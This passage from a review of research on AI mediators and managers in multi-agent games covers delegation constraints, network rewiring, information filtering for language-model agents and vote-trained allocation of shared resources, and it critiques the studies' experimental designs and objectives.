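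In games with random payoffs, the Pareto Mediator and the Punishing Mediator did equally well with two agents and two actions each. The Punishing Mediator fell behind as the number of agents or actions grew, and with many actions hardly any agents delegated to it. The Pareto Mediator also did much better in a game where agents have to find partners, and its advantage grew with the number of agents.

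A third experiment used Yelp restaurant ratings to compare the Pareto Mediator with a central planner that assigned every diner a table to maximize total predicted enjoyment. When the predictions were exact, the mediator did almost as well as the planner. When diners also had strong tastes that the ratings did not reveal, the mediator did much better, because the planner sent people to restaurants they disliked. The mediator's diners could limit the damage from such mistakes by declining and booking for themselves.

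The last experiment used Cleanup, a game in which agents pick apples and clean a river. At the start of each episode, two agents could choose whether to delegate for the whole episode. They learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and the average reward and the worse-off agent's reward both rose well above their levels without a mediator. With the Punishing Mediator, agents never learned to delegate, and the worse-off agent did much worse than with no mediator. However, this version of the Pareto Mediator played a joint policy that McAleer and colleagues had trained in advance to maximize total reward, and that training did not enforce the guarantee that no delegating agent would lose.

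In the full method, the mediator also needs the delegating agents' payoffs for every combination of moves it considers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. McAleer and colleagues searched every combination only in small games and used approximations elsewhere.

### Learning what agents will accept

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent has one extra action, "commit", which lets the mediator act on its behalf. The agents that commit form a coalition, and the mediator learns a policy for every possible coalition. The mediator's reward is the sum of the coalition members' rewards.

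A mediator with only this goal, which Ivanov and colleagues call "naive", was enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents committed about 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both had committed and about 1% of the time when only one had. But it fails in the public goods game for the same reason as the Pareto Mediator. It contributes on behalf of any two agents that commit, so the third doesn't commit.

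Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. Write C for the coalition and Vᵢ(C) for the total reward agent i can expect when that coalition forms. On average over the coalitions that arise:

for agents that commit: Vᵢ(C) ≥ Vᵢ(C without i)

for agents that stay out: Vᵢ(C with i) ≥ Vᵢ(C)

The first constraint protects members from a coalition that would use them for the others' benefit. The second removes the gain from free-riding. In training, each constraint becomes a weight in the mediator's reward. When the mediator chooses a move for agent i, it maximizes:

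the coalition's total reward + λᵢ × (agent i's reward) − Σ νⱼ × (reward of each agent j outside)

Each constraint's weight grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks when it is satisfied by a margin. To adjust the weights, the mediator must estimate what each agent would have earned by making the opposite choice. During training, it therefore needs every agent's observations and rewards, including those of agents that never commit. After training, it needs only the observations of the agents it acts for.

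In the public goods game, the constraints lead to a mixed strategy. If two agents commit and the mediator contributes for each with probability p, the third agent gets 4p/3 by staying out. Committing would give it 1, so it stops gaining from free-riding at p = 0.75. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.77. The table shows average rewards on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody does:

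| Number of agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive mediator still got two of them to cooperate. With ten or more, almost all cooperation disappeared. With the constrained mediator, over 90% of agents committed in all three games.

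Another experiment tested the first constraint in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2. The second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first agent 5 and the second nothing. The naive mediator learned to sacrifice the second agent, because the total payoff of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation, and the second agent stopped committing. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time, and both agents almost always committed. These frequencies give the first agent about 3.2 and the second about 1.2.

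Unlike the taxpayers in the AI Economist, the second agent therefore influenced what the mediator learned by being free to leave. But this freedom protected the agent only up to the value of leaving, which was 1. Almost all the gains from cooperation went to the first agent, because the mediator, like MetaGrad, maximizes only a total.

All of these games are small, and Ivanov and colleagues chose them because the best joint behavior is obvious. The experiments therefore show that a mediator can learn to win agents' consent, but they don't test whether it can do so while also working out a difficult joint plan.

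### Longer commitments

Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long a commitment lasts. With a commitment window of k, an agent can commit only at every k-th step, and the mediator then controls it for k steps. A longer window gives the mediator more power, because each agent has to gain only on average over the window.

In a two-step game, mutual defection gives each agent 0 in both steps. Mutual cooperation in the first step gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4. In the second step, it gives each agent 2. With a window of one step, the first agent committed only in the second step. With a window of two steps, it had to accept or reject both steps together, and it committed 99% of the time.

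Ignoring discounting, the longer window raises the total payoff from 4 to 7 but lowers the first agent's from 2 to 1. The agent still agrees because declining would give it 0. The mediator has bundled a bad step with a good one, so the agent can no longer decline only the bad one.

Longer windows can also benefit everyone. In a ten-turn version of the public goods game, three agents could invest half of their holdings in the pool each turn and keep the proceeds. Lengthening the window from one turn to all ten raised the constrained mediator's result from 0.478 to 0.986 on the same scale, and the naive mediator's from 0.145 to 0.963.

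The constraints hardly mattered in the second case because agents that have to decide once for all ten turns prefer to commit. If all three agents hold the same amount, one that free-rides by staying out for a single turn multiplies its holdings by 1.67, compared with 1.5 if it commits. But an agent that stays out for the whole game grows 1 unit to about 16, while three agents that commit throughout get about 58 each.

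### The cost of staying out

All these mediators let agents decline, but the value of that choice depends on what happens to those who do. In the following two cases, an agent that declines does no worse than it would without a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section, an agent that stays out and defects against a delegator gets 1, the same as it would without a mediator. In the three-agent public goods game with the constrained mediator, an agent that stays out while the others commit gets 1, compared with 0 without one.

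If one diner books their own table, the Punishing Mediator sends everyone else to that diner's restaurant. If the restaurant has two tables for one and nine other diners turn up, the diner's chance of eating falls to 2 in 10. Without a mediator, the others would have spread out. Diners can still decline the mediator, but a sensible diner would hardly ever do so.

The guaranteed payoff doesn't capture this loss because it already covers the case where the others do their worst, and a mediator usually has only the moves that the delegating agents already had. But the mediator can make that worst case more likely by coordinating a punishment that agents acting separately would have no reason to carry out.

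A mediator that sees an outsider's move before choosing its own, as McAleer and colleagues assume, can lower the outsider's guaranteed payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays at random breaks even on average against any opponent that can't see its move first. If its opponent delegates to a Punishing Mediator, the agent loses every round.

Ivanov and colleagues stress that their mediator does not punish outsiders and only makes the coalition cooperate less when someone is missing. That is true in the public goods game, where withholding contributions is the only way to affect an outsider. But as long as the weight νⱼ is positive, the mediator's reward rises when the outsider's reward falls. In a game like Cleanup, where agents can fire a beam that hurts others, the same training could teach a mediator to fire it at outsiders. This incentive would weaken once staying out was no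 better than committing.

Both constraints also compare committing with staying out while the mediator is present, not with playing the original game. Suppose an agent would earn 5 without a mediator. A mediator that offers it 3 for committing and leaves it 2 for staying out satisfies both constraints, and this arrangement improves the mediator's objective if the other agents gain more than the first one loses. The regulator of Yan and colleagues could not do this because it must leave every agent with at least its baseline payoff. The Pareto Mediator comes closer to that standard for agents that delegate, but it does not account for harm to those that don't.

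An agent that delegates keeps its goal but lets the mediator choose its actions until the window ends. It can reconsider at every step if the window is one step long, but if the window lasts the whole game, it decides only once, before seeing how the mediator behaves in that game.

### Later mediators and language-model agents

The mediator in Dodwadmath and Maghsudi's *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has much less control over what agents do, since it only chooses which agent moves first. In the earlier dinner game, the leader gets 2 and the follower 1, so two people who dine together repeatedly can even out their payoffs by taking turns to lead. The mediator learns whom to pick to raise the lowest total payoff. It keeps a record of past rewards, so it can let agents lead again if they have used the role fairly. Agents can still choose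 any of their actions, but they can't opt out of the order of moves.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were the first to test mediators with language-model agents, in *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximize their own points in four social dilemmas. Each agent proposed a plan for an untrained mediator, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates. The agents then chose one plan by vote, and each decided whether to delegate to the mediator.

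On a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation, average payoffs rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. Contracts in which agents pay one another reached 0.80. Most of the shortfall came from weaker models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.86, while GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. It sometimes identified delegating as the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population whose users switch to whichever models earn more, and the agents came to cooperate fully under mediation. Without a mechanism, this switching reduced cooperation even further.

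As with trained agents, adding a third participant made cooperation harder. Mediation achieved about 83% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 47% in a three-player public goods game, where the agents also proposed worse plans.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests mediators in a marketplace. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, the agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. Under mediation, both sides could delegate a trade to a neutral program, which guaranteed delivery. During the 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 agents programmed to always cheat.

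The honest agents earned an average of 1,556 with mediation and 1,209 with communication alone. They used the mediator for 58% of trades. With contracts they averaged 1,130, slightly less than with communication alone, although contracts had done best in the simpler games of Tewolde and colleagues. Ng and Shen blame the number of steps a contract required, which left agents with about a third as many trades as under mediation. Delegating to the mediator took a single action and carried no fee.

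Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models and tried six sets of instructions for sabotage. The most effective set reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%, mainly because the models spread rumors that nobody could check about real trades. But the first set raised earnings by 14%. Each condition was run only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance, and the experiment that found a 29% advantage for mediation also needs repeating.

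*AI Mediators* (2025) argues for extending mediation to the design of agents, including their prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Companies and other owners make these choices strategically, because an agent's performance depends on the agents it meets. A mediator at this level could change what the agents try to achieve, so the owners, rather than the agents, would be free to decline.

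## Changing who interacts with whom

Some managers decide who interacts with whom and leave every move to the agents, whereas a mediator needs agents to delegate their moves to it. Who interacts with whom matters in a social dilemma because a cooperator does well among cooperators and badly among defectors, and because behavior spreads between agents in contact. Chen and Heydari (2024), in *Adaptive Network Intervention for Complex Systems*, trained a manager that can act only by changing the network that connects the agents.

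### One link per step

Each agent in their simulation is either a cooperator, which always cooperates, or a defector, which always defects. At every step, it plays a prisoner's dilemma with each agent it is linked to. No payoff in this version is above zero:

| Link between | Payoffs | Total for the link |
|---|---|---|
| two cooperators | −0.5 and −0.5 | −1 |
| a cooperator and a defector | −4 and 0 | −4 |
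| two defectors | −3 and −3 | −6 |

With probability p, each agent then looks at one of its neighbors and copies that neighbor's type if the neighbor earned more in total during the step. Agents do this instead of choosing a best response, and if p is 0 they never change type.

The manager sees the whole network and tries to maximize social welfare by adding or removing one link per step, as long as the network stays connected. Chen and Heydari set the one-link limit to represent limited authority. In a real organization, rewiring costs money, laws restrict what a manager may do, and people may resist a manager who interferes too much. This manager has to decide which single relationship matters most at each step, while most of the managers described so far can reset a tax or a payment for the whole population at once.

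### Choosing an agent, then its partner

With 20 agents there are 190 possible links and about 10⁵⁷ possible networks, so the manager can't learn about each network separately. It uses a graph neural network, which builds a description of each agent from the agent's surroundings. The description starts with the agent's own features. Each layer of the network then updates it:

new description = U(old description, average of the neighbors' messages)

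Each neighbor sends a message computed from that neighbor's current description. The neural network learns both U and the function that produces the messages, and applies the same functions to every agent, so it needs no separate rule for each possible network of agents. After one layer, an agent's description reflects its neighbors. After two layers, the number Chen and Heydari used, it also reflects its neighbors' neighbors. Adding many more layers would make all the agents' descriptions look alike.

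The manager also splits its decision into two stages, which is why Chen and Heydari call the method hierarchical graph reinforcement learning. One component picks an agent, and a second picks that agent's partner. The manager then adds a link between the two, or removes it if they are already linked. With N agents, choosing among all pairs at once would mean comparing N(N − 1)/2 options. Choosing in two stages means comparing N agents and then N − 1 partners. That is 39 options instead of 190 with 20 agents, and 1,999 instead of 499,500 with 1,000 agents.

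Both components use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run value of each option and the manager picks the option with the highest estimate. If the components learned together, they would face the same non-stationarity as a manager and its agents. Chen and Heydari therefore trained the second component first, with agents picked at random, and then froze it while the first component learned which agents to pick. The drawback is that the second component never adjusts to the agents that the trained first component selects.

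### Three rates of copying

Chen and Heydari trained managers for 10,000 games on networks of 10 and 20 agents that started with half of all possible links on average. Games lasted 50 steps with 10 agents and 100 steps with 20. In 1,000 test games at each copying probability, the two-stage manager achieved higher welfare than random changes and than a standard deep Q-learning manager that chose among all links at once. The standard manager was slightly better than random changes with 10 agents and about as good with 20. The two-stage manager differs from the standard one in both its graph network and its split decision, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

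All the managers did worse as copying became more frequent. Chen and Heydari illustrate what happened in the 20-agent network with one example game for each probability:

- At p = 0, where agents never change type, the manager linked cooperators to one another and cut most links that involved defectors. The result was a dense core of cooperators with defectors loosely attached around it.
- At p = 0.5, 3 of 13 cooperators had turned into defectors by the middle of the game, but the other 10 were still cooperating at the end. The manager concentrated on cutting links between cooperators and defectors, through which defection spreads, and left more of the links between defectors in place.
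- At p = 1, every cooperator had become a defector by mid-game. The manager then kept removing links between defectors until the network was sparse.

Averages over many games support the general pattern, but the counts of surviving cooperators come from a single game. The final network at p = 1 is also less like a chain than Chen and Heydari's description suggests. Agents had 2 links each on average, and the two most distant agents were 8 links apart. The ends of a 20-agent chain would be 19 links apart, so the network must have had many branches.

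### A score that may reward cutting links

Since no link has a positive total, how the manager's objective adds them up matters a great deal. If welfare is the sum of all payoffs, removing any link raises it immediately, even a link between two cooperators. Twenty cooperators all linked to one another would score −9.5 each, which is worse than the −6 each for twenty defectors with two links each, the outcome Chen and Heydari call a collapse.

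The other natural choice is to average over links. Links between cooperators then raise the score, because their total of −1 is the best a link can have. But a population of only defectors scores −6 per link however many links it has, so the manager would gain nothing by removing more.

Averaging over links explains why the manager built a dense core of cooperators at p = 0, and summing explains why it kept pruning links at p = 1 after everyone had defected, but neither explains both. Chen and Heydari divide their reported scores by the number of agents, which suggests a sum, but they also describe extra links to cooperators as good for welfare.

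If the score is a sum, part of the manager's advantage could come from removing links alone. A network of 20 agents starts with about 95 links and needs only 19 to stay connected, so 76 removals would bring it to the minimum, well within a game of 100 steps. Welfare would usually rise with these removals even if the manager ignored who cooperated. Random changes, by contrast, would leave the network with about half of all possible links. Comparing the learned manager with a rule that removes a link at every step would show how much the manager adds, but Chen and Heydari did not test such a rule.

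The same payoffs affect who gets copied. A defector whose only link is to a cooperator earns 0, the highest possible total, while that cooperator earns −4 or less, so if the cooperator looks at the defector, it will copy it. Defectors linked to several other defectors earn much less, so other agents have less reason to copy them. This gives the manager a second reason to leave links between defectors alone at p = 0.5, besides the urgency of protecting cooperators.

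### What the test of authority left out

Chen and Heydari conclude that a manager needs the right amount of authority. They argue that the system can collapse, as it did at p = 1, if the manager has too little, and that agents may feel coerced and refuse to follow if it has too much. In the abstract, they list "agent rebellion" among the failures that the right level of authority prevents.

The experiments give some support to the first half of this argument. At p = 1, all 20 agents may change type in each step, while the manager can change one link. At p = 0.5, about 10 agents consider changing, and the manager saved most of the cooperators. So the same authority can be enough when agents copy slowly and too little when they copy fast. But every experiment limited the manager to one link per step, and a manager that could change two or five might also have failed at p = 1.

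The second half was not tested. The agents had no way to refuse a link, leave the network or punish the manager, so they could not have rebelled however much authority the manager had. An agent without links earns 0 and no agent inside the network can earn more, so the payoffs would have given agents a reason to leave if they could. The arrangement therefore meets individual rationality only for agents that earn exactly 0. The manager can also lower an agent's guaranteed payoff by adding links, since each new link could reduce its payoff by another 3 even if it defects.

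Agents pass two of the four tests of autonomy because they keep their goals and their two actions, but they fail a third because they can't decline. It is less clear whether they keep undistorted information, the fourth test. They can observe and copy only their neighbors, so a manager that changes their links also determines whose success they see.

Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, accept that Chen, Heydari and their collaborators have shown that learned managers can steer autonomous agents, but object that all the evidence comes from abstract environments such as grid worlds and random networks. In their own simulation of aerial firefighting, a coordinator trained on an easier fire did no better than random tactics on a harder one, while a coordinator trained on both did well on both. The aircraft carry out the tactics the coordinator assigns, so the experiment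 concerns changing conditions rather than agents with their own goals. A network manager would face a similar problem if nobody knew in advance how readily its agents copy one another.

### Recommending links to people

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a network manager on people who could reject its changes. Groups of 16 participants recruited online played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a participant either cooperated with all their neighbors, paying 0.05 per neighbor to give each of them 0.10, or defected and paid nothing. Defecting always earned more in that round.

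After each round, the manager, which McKee and colleagues call a social planner, took the network and everyone's latest choice as input. It then recommended links to make or break, and the participants involved accepted or rejected each recommendation.

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people can provide, so the planner trained on bots, for up to 50 million simulated rounds. McKee and colleagues fitted the bots to the behavior of participants in the comparison groups. After the first round, a bot cooperates with probability:

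1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ))

Here s is the number of neighbors, n the number who cooperated, r the share who cooperated, and θ the bot's own disposition. The bots accepted recommendations with one of four fitted probabilities, depending on whether the recommendation was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated. The planner therefore had to learn which changes were worth proposing to players who might refuse.

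McKee and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. One never changed the network. Another recommended changing 30% of all possible links at random. The third followed a rule from earlier research: it separated defectors from cooperators, then linked cooperators to one another, and added a few random changes. About 70% of participants cooperated in the first round. By the last round, the groups had moved far apart:

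| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Learned planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Only the learned planner raised cooperation above its starting level. Groups under it also earned more and had little inequality. Its advantage was clearer than that of the AI Economist's taxes in their test with people. One likely reason is that McKee and colleagues fitted their simulated players to human behavior in the same game.

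### A planner that was lenient with defectors

The planner recommended 99% of the possible new links between cooperators and almost always recommended breaking links between defectors. Early in the game, it often recommended connecting defectors to cooperators, but later it increasingly recommended separating them. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

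Under the learned planner, cooperators ended up in a well-connected core, as in Chen and Heydari's network at p = 0. But defectors at the edge had few neighbors, almost all of them cooperators, whereas the clustering rule tended to leave defectors connected to one another. Earlier researchers had explained the success of clustering as a kind of ostracism, which makes defection less profitable. With the learned planner, people increasingly cooperated even though defectors on average never earned less than cooperators.

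That finding is a problem for the way Chen and Heydari's agents learn, because a population that copied whoever earned more would have drifted toward defection under this planner. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity also influenced people's choices. If someone tends to do what their neighbors do, moving them into a small cooperative neighborhood can change their behavior even though defecting still earns more.

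The payoffs also help explain why the two managers treat mixed pairs so differently. In McKee and colleagues' game, a link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05 to the group's total, because the defector gains 0.10 and the cooperator loses 0.05. In Chen and Heydari's game, such a link subtracts 4. The training objective of McKee and colleagues' planner included the group's earnings, so its leniency may reflect both the immediate 0.05 gain and the effect of leniency on defectors.

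Three follow-up studies tested what made the planner work. In the first, McKee and colleagues replaced the neural network with a table of probabilities based only on the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, the probability of recommending that a cooperator and a defector break their link rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. With 14 new groups, the table did as well as the learned planner. As with the AI Economist's tax rates, reinforcement learning helped find the policy but wasn't needed to run it.

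The other two studies ruled out the simpler explanation that people cooperate more when they have more links. Cooperation fell under a planner that reproduced the number of links without basing them on anyone's choices, and it fell even faster under one that connected people as densely as possible.

Participants could reject any of the planner's recommendations, so this manager does much better than Chen and Heydari's on the option to decline. Their guaranteed payoff also stayed at 0, because a defector pays nothing whatever the neighbors do. But the network changed only through the planner's recommendations, so participants could refuse a new neighbor and couldn't propose one. They also couldn't leave the planner for another. McKee and colleagues suggest adding an exit option in future work. They also suggest having a language model explain the recommendations, which would help people judge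 what they are agreeing to.

### Choosing the whole network at once

A companion paper, *Resource Governance in Networked Systems via Integrated Variational Autoencoders and Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Heydari, 2024), removes the limit on the manager's authority and lets it choose the entire communication network at every step. The agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding, but each can see only part of the area. Linked agents share what they see, and the manager incurs a penalty of 0.1 for each link.

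To make the choice manageable, Chen and Heydari first trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses data into a few numbers and the other reconstructs the data from them. For 10 agents, it reduced each interaction network to 10 numbers. The manager chooses those numbers, and the second neural network turns them into an interaction network. Similar interaction networks have similar numbers, so the manager can improve its choice through small adjustments.

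This manager balanced task performance against communication better than the alternatives did, with both 4 and 10 agents. With 10 agents, a method that decided on each link separately did no better than random, even on the easiest task. The learned manager used dense networks for roughly the first 10 steps, when many agents could see nothing useful, and switched to sparse ones as the agents approached the landmarks.

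These results don't show what happens when a manager has more authority over agents in conflict. The agents had finished learning before the manager's training began, and they shared a task, so none had a reason to resist. The same limitation applies to *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, in which a language model is trained by reinforcement learning to decide which other models communicate with one another and to write their instructions. The trained model outperforms any of its workers alone, but the workers' role is to carry out its plan.

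### Leaving the links alone and filtering information

A manager can also keep the network fixed and control what passes through it, whether that is a share of a resource or information about other agents. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, chose information. Their 20 agents, all running Llama 3 70B, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a random network for 20 steps. After the first step, each agent always saw what it and its opponent had done last time. The manager decided whether to add records of how often agents had cooperated in the past, and whose:

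| What agents see besides the last moves | Average cooperation | Cooperation at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 80% |
| The two players' own records | 11% | 4% |
| The agent's record and its neighborhood's | 76% | 88% |
| Whatever the manager chooses for each agent | 88% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues averaged each result over only 10 games, but the differences are large. They also divided welfare by the number of interactions, which avoids the ambiguity in the network manager's score. However, the agents' behavior depended heavily on wording. After one sentence was added to the opening prompt asking the model to act as if it were taking part, agents went from almost never cooperating in the first step to cooperating about half the time.

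Separate tests of the language model show that such a manager can promote cooperation by revealing good records of past cooperation and hiding bad ones. After mutual cooperation, an agent always cooperated again if it knew only that outcome, but never did if it also learned that it and its neighborhood had rarely cooperated. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time when it saw no records and 100% of the time when it saw good ones.

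The journal version, *Adaptive Information Modulation* (Chen, Ilami and colleagues, 2026), presents this control over information as a way to preserve agents' autonomy, because the manager changes neither the payoffs nor the network. The manager shows agents only true information, but it selects that information for its effect on them, and they can't ask for what it leaves out. The earlier version describes top-down changes to a network as contrary to agents' autonomy and cites McKee and colleagues' planner as an example. Yet the people in that experiment could reject any change to their links, while the language-model agents had no control over what the manager showed them.

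## Sharing out a common pool among people

A manager that divides a shared resource has more power than one that only recommends links, because it decides how much of the resource each person can use. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained such a manager in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* and tested it on groups of four people who played online for real money.

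The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each of 40 rounds, the manager divides it among the players. Each player returns as much of their share as they like and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40% when they re-enter the pool, but a pool that falls to zero never recovers. The manager's objective is to maximize the total amount the players keep.

Suppose the manager gives each player 50. If everyone returns five sevenths of that and keeps about 14.3, the pool grows back to 200, and the group can repeat this indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 earns more than three times as much in that round but leaves a pool of only 150 for the next one. This is a social dilemma, and the manager can influence it only through the size of the shares.

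For comparison, Koster and colleagues wrote a family of simple rules. After an equal first round, a player's share of a pool of size R is:

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's last return / all players' last returns)

With w = 1, everyone gets the same share, so players who return nothing lose no more than anyone else. With w = 0, shares are proportional to what players returned. A player who returns nothing in one round therefore gets nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is permanently excluded.

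### Training on imitations of people

Like McKee and colleagues' network planner, this manager practiced on simulated people. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They recorded people playing 537 games, some under simple rules and some under an early prototype of the manager.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network predicts how much a player will return, based on the current shares, everyone's last returns and the size of the pool. It also has a memory of earlier rounds.
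3. They trained the manager by reinforcement learning on groups of four imitations.
4. They stopped the training and tested the manager on new people.

The imitations require no theory of what people want, whereas the agents in the AI Economist maximize a utility function that the researchers chose. In the first test, 640 new participants played in 160 groups, 40 for each way of dividing the pool:

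| Division of the pool | Games with anyone still active at the end | Games with all four still active | Gini index of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned manager | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The figure is uncertain because the paper gives 55% as a share of the games that lasted. That share would not be a whole number of games, but 55% of all 40 games is exactly 22.

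Koster and colleagues report that players kept about 150% more under the learned manager than under proportional sharing, the best of the simple rules. The pool did not last significantly longer, but more players were still taking part. Earnings were most equal under the two rules that usually emptied the pool, because everyone earned little.

### Short exclusions and a simple rule

The learned manager divided the pool fairly equally when it was full and more unequally when it ran low. To check that the manager was responding to the pool's size, the researchers gave it false pool sizes in simulated games, and its divisions changed accordingly. It also typically gave defectors nothing for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. This offer allowed them to start contributing again, which players excluded under the proportional rule cannot do.

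Koster and colleagues then tried to reproduce this behavior by letting w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

They chose the exponent by testing many values on the imitations. With an exponent of 22, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets 50 from a pool of 200, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180 and less than 0.1 from a pool of 150. The other players therefore rebuild the pool first, and the defector comes back when there is enough for a useful share. With lower exponents, defectors came back earlier but received too little to take part properly.

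In a second experiment with new people, the simple rule and the learned manager did equally well on total earnings, and both beat proportional sharing. The simple rule also produced less inequality than either. The researchers then trained a second manager on imitations of people who had played under these better rules. In a test with 80 groups per method, players earned more under the new manager than under the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

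Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the learned manager, and were more willing to play under it again. Each player rated only the manager they had played under. The instructions also favored the simple rule, because they explained how it would respond to a full or an empty pool but told players under the learned manager only that it aimed to maximize everyone's earnings. The ratings therefore don't show how people would judge a learned manager whose policy had been explained to them.

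A final experiment tested whether the learned manager's success would fade as people gained experience with it. Groups played three games in a row, and under the learned manager their earnings rose from the first game to the third. Under proportional sharing, earnings fell, even though players were told that the pool would last if everyone kept 29% of their share.

### A manager trained to win votes

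The researchers chose total earnings as the objective, and players might prefer another. In an earlier experiment, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a manager to win players' votes (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022). They used the votes to train the manager, rather than to replace it as in the LLM Economist.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One always gets 10, and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players can keep their coins or put them into a fund, which grows by 60%. A manager then divides the fund among the players. After ten rounds under each of two managers, players vote on which one will run a final, paid block of rounds. Each manager's chance of being used equals its share of the votes, so nobody gains by voting strategically.

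Three competing rules came from traditional ideas of fairness. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times their contribution. A liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins each player contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts as much as giving 10 out of 10.

The liberal egalitarian rule can discourage the richest player from contributing. If the players have 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contribute everything, the fund grows to 25.6 and each gets 6.4. The richest player ends up with 3.6 fewer coins than if they had contributed nothing. In the experiments, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

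The researchers again trained the manager on imitations, which also voted. An imitation was more likely to vote for the manager that had paid it more relative to its starting coins, because this had best predicted people's votes in pilot studies. An extra coin for a player with 2 coins therefore counted five times as much as one for a player with 10, which pushed the manager toward helping the poor. New participants then voted between the learned manager and each rival:

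| Rival | Votes for the learned manager |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Manager trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned manager mostly followed the liberal egalitarian rule but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over that rule disappeared in the most unequal groups, where it won 47.4% of the votes, a difference from an even split that could be due to chance.

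The human referees were 61 former players who had practiced for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less willing than the learned manager to give the richest player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had.

### Majorities and minorities

A manager that maximizes votes can win them by sacrificing a minority. A rule that pays three players 1 coin more than a rival rule, and the fourth player 5 coins less, should win three votes out of four. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game, where the majority is poor, and suggest adding protection for minorities to the manager's objective.

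The manager trained on rational players came close to this outcome. In unequal groups, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left the poorer players worse off too, and the manager lost the vote. The rich player was protected because they could keep all 10 coins and the others needed those coins, so a minority whose contributions nobody needed would not have this protection.

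That freedom also means the manager can't lower anyone's guaranteed payoff below their starting coins. In the common-pool game, by contrast, players own nothing until the manager gives them a share. They keep their own goals and can return as much of their share as they like, but a player the manager excludes has no choice to make until the manager offers them a share again.

A broader objection concerns the word "democratic". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, argue that democracy also requires political leadership, organized groups and deliberation, during which people may change their minds. Players in this experiment could not discuss the rules or propose their own. The objection limits what the vote shares can justify, though it doesn't change the shares themselves. Players chose between two unexplained rules after ten rounds of each,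 and a majority in such a vote is weak grounds for imposing the winning rule on anyone. Koster and colleagues present the method as a way to develop policies, and they reject "AI government". Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, later accepted that training on votes leaves out deliberation and institutions.

### Many pools on a network

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the common-pool problem to 50 simulated agents on a network. Each agent is the center of a pool that it shares with its neighbors, so an agent with four neighbors belongs to five pools. Cooperators contribute to all their pools, the pools grow, and the manager divides each one among its members. An agent can cooperate only if it has at least one unit for each of its pools.

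Agents learn by copying. In each step, agent i looks at a random neighbor j and adopts its strategy with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two agents' latest payoffs. If the neighbor earned 2 more, the agent copies it 88% of the time.

When the manager divided every pool equally, cooperation collapsed. Proportional division kept about half the agents cooperating, with a Gini index of about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the learned manager brought cooperation close to 100% over 200 steps, with a Gini index of about 0.3.

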